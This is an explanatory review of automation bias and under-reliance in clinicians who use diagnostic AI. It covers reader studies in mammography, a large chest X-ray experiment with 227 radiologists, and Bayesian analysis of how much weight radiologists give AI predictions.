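# Automation bias and compensatory skepticism in clinicians who review AI outputs, and how reader studies and simulation trials measure them

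## What over-trust and over-distrust of diagnostic AI mean

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own correct judgment. It matters in medicine because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now mark suspicious areas on scans, propose diagnoses and estimate risks, while a clinician reviews the output and makes the decision. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's new role as that of a reviewer and warns that people do not always review well. Some clinicians follow wrong suggestions, and some, including the same people at other times, discount correct ones. Distrust that grows in response to AI errors or warnings can be called "compensatory skepticism".

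Trusting diagnostic AI too much or too little can lead a radiologist to miss the same cancer. Suppose the AI fails to mark a small cancer on a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist would have noticed the faint density when reading alone and recalled the woman for further tests, but trusts the AI too much and passes the unmarked image as normal. Now suppose the AI does mark the cancer. The radiologist has already dismissed a dozen false marks that morning, trusts the AI too little, and dismisses this one as well, so the woman goes home without further tests.

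Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured how readers perform when AI misses a cancer. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers chose cases on which the AI often failed, including 14 cancers it missed and 14 normal mammograms it falsely marked. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) fell from 71% when reading alone to 39% with the AI.

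The false marks did no comparable harm. On those 14 normal mammograms, median specificity (the share of healthy patients whom a reader correctly clears) rose from 21% to 39%. In one normal case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious unaided, but only two did when the screen showed three false AI prompts. These readers seem to have relied on the absence of AI marks but discounted the marks that did appear. They may instead simply have recalled fewer women in the second round, which alone would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. These two results cannot rule that out. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience working with AI.

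### Automation bias and its two errors

The idea of automation bias came from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied people who flew simulated aircraft with automated aids, and they used the term for the way the aids led people into error. In *Automation*, the final report to NASA on part of that work, Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not detect it, as when a radiologist passes a cancer that the AI did not mark. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. An example is a radiologist who orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the AI marked it.

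One of Skitka's experiments shows why a comparison with unaided people is necessary. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task with 100 events that required a response, and half of the students had an automated monitor that prompted them. At six events the monitor gave no prompt, and students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without one, so ordinary inattention explains few of the monitor group's misses. At six other events the monitor gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate and the monitor was not, but they followed the monitor an average of 3.92 times out of six.

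Even so, the monitor helped students respond correctly to more events, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it. Students who had it also underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when the true figure was 94%. Underestimating a tool evidently does not stop people from following its mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. Health research has often measured the attitude. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 explicitly measured trust, 41 of them mainly through self-report.

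Researchers later documented automation bias in clinical decision support, software that advises on the care of individual patients. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on health care, described the same mix of benefit and error that Skitka had seen in simulated flight. Performance usually improved overall, but the improvement came with new errors that researchers often failed to recognize. Text-generating AI may make matters worse, since fluent and assured wording can convey more confidence than the output warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent narrative review, raises that concern but cites no study that tested it directly.

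Three other problems are easily confused with automation bias. One is complacency, or poor monitoring, in which the clinician stops looking for errors because the system rarely makes any. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when a system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Automation bias can occur without complacency, as when a clinician studies the image, sees contrary evidence and still defers to the AI. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on both, concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays the central part in both.

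Anchoring is the habit of staying near the first answer one sees, whatever its source. A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, which will look like automation bias, while one who has already committed to a diagnosis may anchor on that, which will look like distrust of the AI. Deskilling is a slower process in which long dependence on a tool erodes the ability to work without it. It shows up in the unaided read, when the clinician judges a case without AI output, whereas automation bias can affect clinicians whose unaided skill is intact.

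### Four combinations and two rates

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or discounting it when it is right, whatever the cause. Appropriate reliance means doing neither. To measure any of these, researchers need to know what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's advice, because a radiologist who agrees with the AI may have relied on it or reached the same answer alone.

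Suppose a clinician judges 100 cases, sees the AI's suggestion for each, and then gives a final answer. Each case calls for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall the patient. The counts below are invented.

| Initial judgment | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 60 cases; the clinician stays right in all of them | 10 cases; the clinician keeps the right answer in 6 and abandons it in 4 |
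| **Wrong** | 20 cases; the clinician switches to the right answer in 12 and keeps the wrong one in 8 | 10 cases; the clinician stays wrong in all of them |

In 70 of the cases the clinician and the AI agreed from the start, and those cases reveal almost nothing about reliance. The other 30 yield two rates:

- Over-reliance rate = correct judgments abandoned ÷ all cases in which the clinician was right and the AI wrong = 4 ÷ 10 = 40%.
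- Under-reliance rate = wrong judgments kept ÷ all cases in which the clinician was wrong and the AI right = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use the mirror images of these rates, which they take from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of correct judgments that survive wrong advice, here 60%. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of wrong judgments that right advice corrects, also 60%. Both would be 100% in a perfect reviewer.

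The clinician in the example started with 70 right answers and finished with 78, because the AI's advice corrected 12 errors and caused 4. Two colleagues with the same starting judgments could reach the same total by very different routes:

| Clinician | Correct judgments abandoned, of 10 | Wrong judgments kept, of 20 | Final answers that match the AI, of 100 | Final answers right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
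| Mixed | 4 (40%) | 8 (40%) | 86 | 78 |
| Compliant | 8 (80%) | 4 (20%) | 94 | 78 |
| Skeptical | 0 (0%) | 12 (60%) | 78 | 78 |

The three clinicians have the same final accuracy, but the compliant one catches almost none of the AI's errors, and the skeptical one rejects most of its helpful suggestions. A perfect reviewer would have reached 90, and accepting every suggestion would have given 80.

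Real experiments have the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice that was right in 75% of trials and came with varying amounts of detail. The combined score for appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the least detailed advice to 66.9% with the most detailed, but participants had not become better at telling right advice from wrong. The score rose because they followed the AI more often and its advice was usually right; following it every time would have scored 75%.

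The choice of denominator also affects the measured rates. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found two main ways of counting, each used in about ten. One resembles the calculation above. The other ignores the initial judgment and counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. The mixed clinician's two rates were equal under the first method. Under the second, the over-reliance rate is 14 of 20, or 70%, because it includes the ten cases that the clinician had already got wrong before seeing the advice. The under-reliance rate falls to 8 of 80, or 10%, because the denominator now includes the 60 cases in which the clinician and the AI were both right from the start.

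### Distrust and its causes

"Compensatory skepticism" is not a standard phrase in the literature. Researchers write of under-reliance, disuse (leaving a helpful system unused) or algorithm aversion (losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing it fail). Under-reliance is the broadest of these terms because it describes behaviour and leaves the cause open. One radiologist may reject a correct mark because the software made an error last week, while another may never have given machine advice much weight. Both cases count as under-reliance, but only the first is a reaction to something that happened. To tell them apart, a study has to compare the same person before and after an error or warning, or similar people with and without one.

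The experiment by von Felten and colleagues comes close to such a comparison, but it tested 46 members of the public, not clinicians. Participants read lists of symptoms and judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. Each person used two AI tools in random order. Both tools were right in 30 of the 60 cases shown, but one had been trained on data with far too many dengue cases and kept suggesting dengue. With the balanced tool, people abandoned 42% of their correct judgments when the advice was wrong and kept 45% of their wrong ones when it was right. With the tool that favored dengue, they abandoned 25% of their correct judgments and kept 88% of their wrong ones.

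So participants were better at rejecting bad advice but lost most of the benefit of good advice. A fixed tendency to discount AI advice cannot explain the difference, since the same people used both tools. Von Felten and colleagues think participants noticed the systematic error and began ignoring the tool's advice. That is plausible, but participants also knew that dengue is very rare in Europe, and they may have rejected each dengue suggestion as unlikely without losing trust in the tool overall.

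### Accuracy measures and types of study

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a tool or a reader performs on patients whose true condition is known. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that in a randomized trial of about 106,000 women, sensitivity was 80.5% for AI-supported screening and 73.8% for standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and it depends heavily on prevalence.

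Von Felten and colleagues cite an example that shows this dependence. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is given to 1,000 women, 10 of whom have breast cancer. It flags 8 of the 10 cancers and 99 of the 990 healthy women, so only 8 of 107 flags, about 7%, are correct. Of the 893 women it does not flag, 2 have cancer. A clinician would be right to doubt most of the test's positive results and accept nearly all of its negative ones, but this also makes the rare false negative easy to miss. *Explain To Decide* (2023) therefore recommends stating whether a measure of reliance concerns a system as a whole or one type of output.

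Most of the evidence on clinicians comes from reader studies, in which several clinicians judge the same set of cases, usually with and without AI, and researchers score their judgments against a known truth. Strong and colleagues counted 88 studies of diagnostic interpretation, 67 of which compared people working alone with people using AI. Many studies use a crossover design, in which each clinician reads both with and without AI, with a washout period of some weeks in between so that memories of the cases fade.

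A simulation trial comes closer to practice by having clinicians manage simulated patients. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), 120 medical students in their last two years of training used a simulated system to prescribe drugs for nine scenarios. The researchers varied whether the software's alerts were correct, incorrect or absent, and interrupted the students during some tasks. They counted an omission error when a student missed a prescribing error and a commission error when a student accepted a false alert.

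## How much weight an AI prediction deserves, and how much radiologists give it

Some AI tools flag an image or name a disease, while others give a probability, which a clinician can take into account without fully adopting. The yes-or-no rates in the previous section don't measure this partial influence. For example, a radiologist who raises an estimate from 20% to 30% after seeing the AI's prediction has neither followed nor rejected it. Judging whether that change is too small requires knowing how far the radiologist should have moved, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

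### Bayes' rule when a radiologist and an AI read the same image

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance of disease is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with the disease who show that evidence, divided by the share of people without the disease who show it. For a clinician with an AI system, the rule becomes:

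Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the clinician's evidence × likelihood ratio of the AI's output, given the clinician's evidence

A radiologist and an AI system look at the same X-ray, so part of the AI's output repeats what the radiologist has already seen and should not be counted twice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) write the rule for weighing the AI's output conditional on what the radiologist has already seen, and point out that the AI's overall accuracy rates are not enough to apply it.

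Suppose that 10% of patients sent for a chest X-ray have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint patch that appears in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of those without, which doubles the odds of pneumonia from 1/9 to 2/9, a probability of 18%. The AI then flags pneumonia, as it does for 90% of all patients with pneumonia and 10% of all patients without it, a ratio of 9. If the radiologist multiplies the odds by 9, they become 18/9, a probability of 67%.

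That answer is too high, because the patch the radiologist saw also makes the AI more likely to flag the patient. Among patients with such a patch, the AI flags 96% of those who have pneumonia and 24% of those who do not. The flag therefore multiplies the odds of pneumonia by only 4, from 2/9 to 8/9, which is a probability of 47%. Counting patients gives the same result. Of 10,000 patients, 600 have both pneumonia and a patch, and 2,700 have a patch without pneumonia. The AI flags 576 of the patients with pneumonia and 648 of those without it, so 576 of the 1,224 flagged patients with a patch have pneumonia.

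A radiologist can also give the AI too little weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the AI's likelihood ratio, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Giving the AI half the weight it deserves therefore means halving the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is the same as taking the square root of the ratio. The table shows the result of each way of treating the flag.

| What the radiologist does with the AI's flag | Ratio applied | Final odds | Final probability |
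|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 2/9 | 18% |
| Allows for overlap but gives it half weight | √4 = 2 | 4/9 | 31% |
| Ignores overlap and gives it half weight | √9 = 3 | 6/9 | 40% |
| Allows for overlap and gives it full weight (correct) | 4 | 8/9 | 47% |
| Ignores overlap and gives it full weight | 9 | 18/9 | 67% |

Ignoring overlap raises a radiologist's estimate and underweighting the AI lowers it, so a radiologist who makes both errors ends up closer to the truth than one who makes either alone. If a hospital trains the radiologist at 40% to trust the AI fully but doesn't mention overlap, the estimate rises to 67%, which is further from the truth.

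Theoretical work reaches the same conclusion more generally. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that low trust protects people from an AI whose output is mostly redundant, but also reduces what they gain from a good one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) considers people who ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps them. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a strong one helps. With a lot of overlap, they should never work with the AI, so a weak AI should stay switched off and a strong one should decide alone.

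### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The largest experiment on whether real clinicians make these errors comes from economics. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

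The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which gave a probability for each finding from the image alone. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy, looked at 50 example predictions and had to pass a short comprehension test.

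The researchers used three designs, so that the results would not depend on a washout period alone:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in every condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then read the same patients again with it.

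The first design gives a clean estimate of the average effect. The other two measure the same person's probability for the same case, first without the AI and then with it, as the Bayesian account requires.

To decide which answers were right, the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to read every case and counted a finding as present if the average of their probability estimates exceeded 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with this panel. Most chest findings have no definitive test, and when one exists, doctors order it only for some patients. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, which is a cloudy area in the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

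On these two findings, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving it to them did not improve their performance on average. Without AI or clinical history, their reported probabilities were off by an average of 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI increased this error by 0.003, which is indistinguishable from no effect, while clinical history reduced it by about 4%. Radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI.

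When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Gains in accuracy on some cases cancelled out losses on others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI put the probability of a finding near zero, and less accurate when it gave a middling probability. The predictions also helped when radiologists had been unsure on their own and hurt when they had been confident that the finding was absent. A person who follows Bayes' rule with correct beliefs should never do worse, on average, with more information, so the radiologists were making some error in how they combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment.

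### Two errors in combining the evidence

To find out what, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation that has the same form as the worked example, written in logarithms:

Log-odds with AI = *b* × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + *d* × log-odds without AI

Here *b* is the weight the radiologist gives the AI, and *d* is the weight they give their own judgment. If both equal 1, and the AI's ratio accounts for what the radiologist has already seen, the equation is Bayes' rule. For the square-root reader above, *b* is 0.5.

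The slider readings give the log-odds with and without AI. The AI's likelihood ratio is harder to get, because no one can observe what a radiologist noticed in an image. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions together. The gap between that model's log-odds and the radiologist's unaided log-odds is how far the AI should have moved this radiologist on this case. They also calculated a second version of the ratio that leaves out the radiologist's evidence, as someone would who ignored its overlap with the AI's. A radiologist's unaided reading varies from day to day, so they used other radiologists' readings of the same case to correct for this.

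The version that ignores overlap fitted the radiologists' behaviour far better, scoring 3.25 on a statistic where lower means a better fit. The two versions that allowed for overlap scored 32.22 and 29.27. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. The radiologists acted as if the AI's prediction were independent of their own information, but gave it only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve.

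Agarwal and colleagues call the low relative weight "automation neglect". It is a form of under-reliance, but there is no sign that it was compensatory skepticism. The experiment did not compare radiologists before and after an AI error, and only 16% said in the closing survey they thought the AI was inaccurate.

In the pneumonia example, these weights give a final probability of 32%, when the right answer is 47%. The follow-up decisions in the experiment imply that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed finding, and a radiologist with those values should recommend follow-up whenever the probability is above one in three. At 32%, the radiologist would narrowly decide against follow-up that the correct probability justifies.

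In the example, the two errors partly offset each other. In other cases, ignoring overlap leads the radiologist to adjust in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives a 30% probability for a finding that 15% of patients have. Taken alone, that prediction is a reason for more suspicion. But a radiologist who sees an obvious cloudy area and has already put the probability at 60% may have reason to lower that estimate, because the AI analyzed the same area and would usually have given a higher probability if the finding were real. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' average estimate rose, although Bayes' rule implied that it should fall.

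The researchers sorted the unaided readings by the kind of error that someone who ignores overlap would make. The table shows how much the average error changed when the AI's prediction was available, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Effect of ignoring overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, too small or correct a move | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
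| Right direction, too large a move | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Averaging the rows, weighted by their shares, gives an actual change of about +0.002 and a Bayesian change of about −0.077. Ideal use of the AI would have removed roughly a third of the radiologists' error, but they got none of that improvement. This ideal is demanding because the statistical model behind it learned from the panel's verdicts. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from correcting the radiologists' own miscalibrated probabilities, which would have been possible without AI.

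### Dividing cases between the AI and radiologists

If radiologists cannot effectively combine the AI's prediction with their own assessment, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues considered a system that uses the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who can see the prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at nothing, then looked for the assignments with the lowest total cost as they varied the cost of a missed finding.

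For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, most of them without the AI. This is because, as described above, seeing an AI prediction near zero makes radiologists more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone. When the prediction is in the middle range, radiologists are more accurate than the AI, and seeing the prediction makes them less accurate. If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI.

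The conclusion that radiologists and the AI should usually handle separate cases depends on strong simplifications. The calculation treats one finding at a time, but a single chest X-ray can show several, and it would be hard for a hospital to have the AI assess the heart and a radiologist assess the lungs. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment, but a radiologist who knows that the AI has already taken the easy cases may read the remaining ones differently.

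The benefit may also be modest. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses the readings of the 159 radiologists who saw each patient once and tests another method of choosing among the same three options. When the comparison gave no weight to radiologists' time, the method scored 0.024 higher than the best single option for airspace opacity and 0.025 higher for abnormalities of the heart and central chest, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

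### Which radiologists gain

Instead of choosing which cases to use the AI on, a hospital could choose which radiologists use it. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with the AI on the two main findings, so a hospital that could identify such radiologists in advance could give the AI only to them.

Yu and colleagues tried to do this in a 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine*. They analyzed 140 of the radiologists, the 324 cases and all 15 findings for which the AI gave a prediction. On a 100-point scale, the AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points. On the broadest question, whether the X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from an increase of 8.9 points to a decrease of 5.6 points. Some of this variation is due to chance, because each radiologist read a limited number of cases, but substantial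 variation remained after they statistically corrected for that.

Neither years of experience, specialization in chest radiology, nor previous use of AI tools predicted which radiologists would benefit. When Yu and colleagues combined all three to predict each radiologist's gain, the group with the higher predicted gain improved by 0.07 points and the group with the lower predicted gain by 0.09.

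Unaided skill did not reliably predict the benefit from AI either. Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship between skill and improvement when they measured both on the same cases, but no significant one when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. Reusing the cases makes weak readers seem to gain most, because a radiologist who reads a case badly through bad luck will probably do better on the second attempt even if the AI does not help. Other studies that report larger benefits for less skilled clinicians are open to the same doubt unless they use separate cases for the two measurements.

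Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a more hopeful result among all 227 radiologists by considering skill together with calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their average accuracy. Among radiologists with similar calibration, the less accurate ones gained more from the AI, and among those with similar accuracy, the better calibrated ones gained more. This fits Bayesian reasoning, since people who know how reliable they are can better judge when to defer to the AI. The gain differed by about half a percentage point of accuracy for a typical difference in calibration and by 0.7 points for a typical difference in skill. But Martin did not preregister the analysis, and neither relationship was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match the one Yu and colleagues used. The finding merits further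 study but is too weak to decide who should get the AI.

The quality of the AI's prediction mattered more than any trait of the reader. Yu and colleagues found that when the prediction was within 20 points of the panel's average, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points, but this happened in only 371 readings. The AI's overestimates also did more harm than underestimates of the same size. All of these AI errors occurred naturally. The results show that the same group of clinicians can underweight an AI on average and still be badly misled by its worst mistakes.

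### Under-reliance that other designs miss

Studies that give clinicians deliberately wrong AI suggestions can measure how far accuracy falls when clinicians follow them. They are poorly suited to measuring under-reliance, because a reader who ignores a wrong suggestion gets the best score. Including correct suggestions helps, but a yes-or-no question still records only whether the clinician's answer changed. In the pneumonia example, the radiologist should raise the probability from 18% to 47% but stops at 32%. All three figures are below 50%, so the answer to "is pneumonia more likely than not?" is no before the AI, after it and under ideal use, and the study would not detect the under-reliance.

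The radiologist experiment can detect when radiologists give AI predictions too much or too little weight because it has the radiologist's unaided probability for the same case, AI predictions with their natural mix of good and bad, and an estimate of how much weight each prediction deserved. A radiologist whose accuracy doesn't improve with AI might be discounting its predictions, double-counting shared evidence, or both. The experiment can separate these two mistakes, which look alike in the final answer but have different remedies.

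The evidence that radiologists double-count shared evidence is stronger than the evidence that they give the AI much less weight than their own opinion. The estimate of underweighting takes the radiologists' slider readings literally, but in ordinary practice radiologists write words such as "possible" or "likely" rather than percentages, and someone who says 80% may be right only 60% of the time. When Agarwal and colleagues converted each unaided report into the actual frequency with which the panel found the finding, *b* rose from 0.26 to 0.60 and *d* fell from 0.88 to 0.64, so the AI and the radiologist's own judgment received almost equal weight. The evidence for double-counting held up after this conversion, because the version of the equation that ignores overlap still fitted best by a wide margin.

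The equation may also have the wrong form. Kovach and colleagues asked 377 members of the US public to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise their probability. The same equation gave a *b* of 0.51 and a *d* of 0.78, so these participants also seemed to underweight the AI. But it captured only 42% of the predictable variation in their answers, compared with more than 90% for two simpler rules. People left their probability unchanged in 79% of cases. Their largest revisions came when they had been nearly certain and the AI's verdict contradicted their judgment, where the equation predicts almost no change. Kovach and colleagues found signs of the same pattern when they reanalyzed the radiologists' data. A *b* of 0.26 may thus describe few individual decisions, and could be the average of many cases in which radiologists disregarded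 the AI and a smaller number in which they deferred to it.

The results also depend on which panel sets the reference standard. When the researchers replaced the five experts with the pooled judgments of the other participants, who had read the cases with clinical history, the AI's rank fell from the 78th percentile of radiologists to the 43rd, and its average effect changed from none to a slight increase in error. The pooled participants share the habits of the radiologists they are grading, so this standard may overstate the radiologists' accuracy. But if the AI was middling, its predictions deserved less weight and the radiologists' shortfall was smaller than it appears. The choice of panel had less effect on the finding that confident predictions helped radiologists and uncertain ones harmed their performance.

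CheXpert dates from 2019, and it gave the radiologists only numbers, with no mark on the image and no explanation. A current system may be considerably more accurate, which would make ignoring it more harmful. If it also marked the suspicious area, radiologists might more easily see whether it had detected anything they hadn't. Neither change would necessarily stop double-counting. In Amin and colleagues' model, if the AI keeps improving and people go on using it in the same way, the AI alone eventually outperforms the person using it.

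Finally, the radiologists were reading old cases remotely, with no responsibility for the patients and no chance to learn over months how the AI performed. They still seem to have taken the task seriously. They agreed with the panel about as often as the radiologists who had originally read the scans for the hospital, and those offered a $120 bonus for accuracy did no better than the others. Their lack of experience with the AI is a more serious concern. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs, and found that they rejected 30% of its positive results at first but only 12% by the second year. An experiment that lasts a few sessions measures something closer to the initial rate.

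## Reader studies that show clinicians wrong AI suggestions

Serious AI mistakes are rare unless researchers deliberately select for them, as the experiment with 227 radiologists showed. To study how clinicians respond to such mistakes, researchers therefore choose cases that a real system got wrong or insert errors themselves. Clinicians do worse in all these studies when the suggestion is wrong, but estimates of the drop range from about 4 to about 60 percentage points. Much of that variation arises because the studies used different comparisons.

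### Computer prompts in mammography

These studies began with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marked possible signs of cancer on a mammogram with prompts. In a British trial published in 2004, 50 film readers judged 180 cases with and without prompts from the R2 ImageChecker system, and the prompts had no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity. But the system had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers respond when the system fails to mark a cancer.

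Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, put together a new set of 60 cases with 30 cancers, including 20 that the software had missed. Nine of those 20 had no prompt, and 11 had prompts only in the wrong places. Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the set with prompts and recalled 52% of the women with cancer. To find out whether the software had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to see, the researchers gave the same mammograms, without prompts, to 19 readers who had not seen them before. These readers recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

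The gap was widest for cancers with no prompt, where readers using CAD recalled 21% and the others recalled 46%. For cancers with prompts in the wrong place, the figures were 53% and 66%. Experienced colleagues later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, but the gap for cancers with no prompt remained when those six were excluded, at 33% and 54%.

Missing prompts may not explain all of this gap. The readers using CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly prompted cancers, 81% compared with 90%, although that difference was not statistically significant. They cleared slightly more of the healthy women too, so they may have been less inclined to recall anyone. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. If the nine-point difference on correctly prompted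 cancers reflects a general difference between the groups, the missing prompts account for about 16 of the 25 points.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the rest. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no prompts, or they may have noticed something suspicious and taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that it was harmless. The second habit is understandable because the software had placed about two prompts on every case in an earlier evaluation, so a case with none was more likely to be normal. Some readers also didn't realize how badly the software was performing. Of the 20 readers, ten returned a questionnaire, and five of those thought the prompts were more useful than in the original trial.

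The same group later reanalyzed the original trial, whose average effect of zero had hidden a gain for some readers and a loss for others. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) ranked the 50 readers by their unaided accuracy and the 60 cancers by the share of readers who missed them unaided. The prompts raised the sensitivity of the 44 less accurate readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, while the sensitivity of the six most accurate readers fell by 14.5 points on the 15 harder cancers.

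People often remember the result for the six best readers, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from about 90 readings, so the 14.5-point drop amounts to about 13 decisions, and the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing where the effects were. They also identified the best readers from the same unaided readings they used as the baseline, so some of the six may have ranked high partly through luck. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate cases. Unaided, the six caught 40% of the harder cancers and the other readers caught 29%. With prompts, the six caught about 26%, so luck could explain most of the drop. Povyakalo and colleagues discount this possibility because readers' accuracy ranking was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, but the correlation only narrowly missed significance.

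Their finding about the software itself is better supported. The software correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, so prompts were usually missing on the cancers that readers were likely to miss themselves.

### Twelve wrong suggestions out of forty

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard code that runs from no abnormality, through benign and suspicious findings, to probable and proven cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

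The table combines the accuracy figures with details of the readers' experience from two news reports, *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) and *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023).

| Group | Average years of experience | Experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
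| Inexperienced (11) | 2.8 | 0 to 2 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 5.4 | About 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 15.2 | About 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes these differences as a fall in accuracy, and most later accounts do the same. This is misleading because the radiologists never read the mammograms without a suggestion. Each row compares one group of mammograms with another, and the gap between them combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

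If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have rated only a quarter correctly, correct suggestions raised it by 55 points and wrong ones lowered it by 5. The data are consistent with both possibilities. The second may be closer to the truth for this group, because people with at most two months of mammography experience nearly matched the experts when the suggestion was correct, and they probably could not have done so without copying it.

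The figures also show some under-reliance, which gets much less attention. Every group chose a wrong category in roughly a fifth of the cases where the AI suggested the correct one. Accepting all 40 suggestions, 28 right and 12 wrong, would have given a score of 70%. Weighting the table's percentages by the same split gives about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Most of these radiologists would therefore have scored higher by accepting every suggestion from the fake AI.

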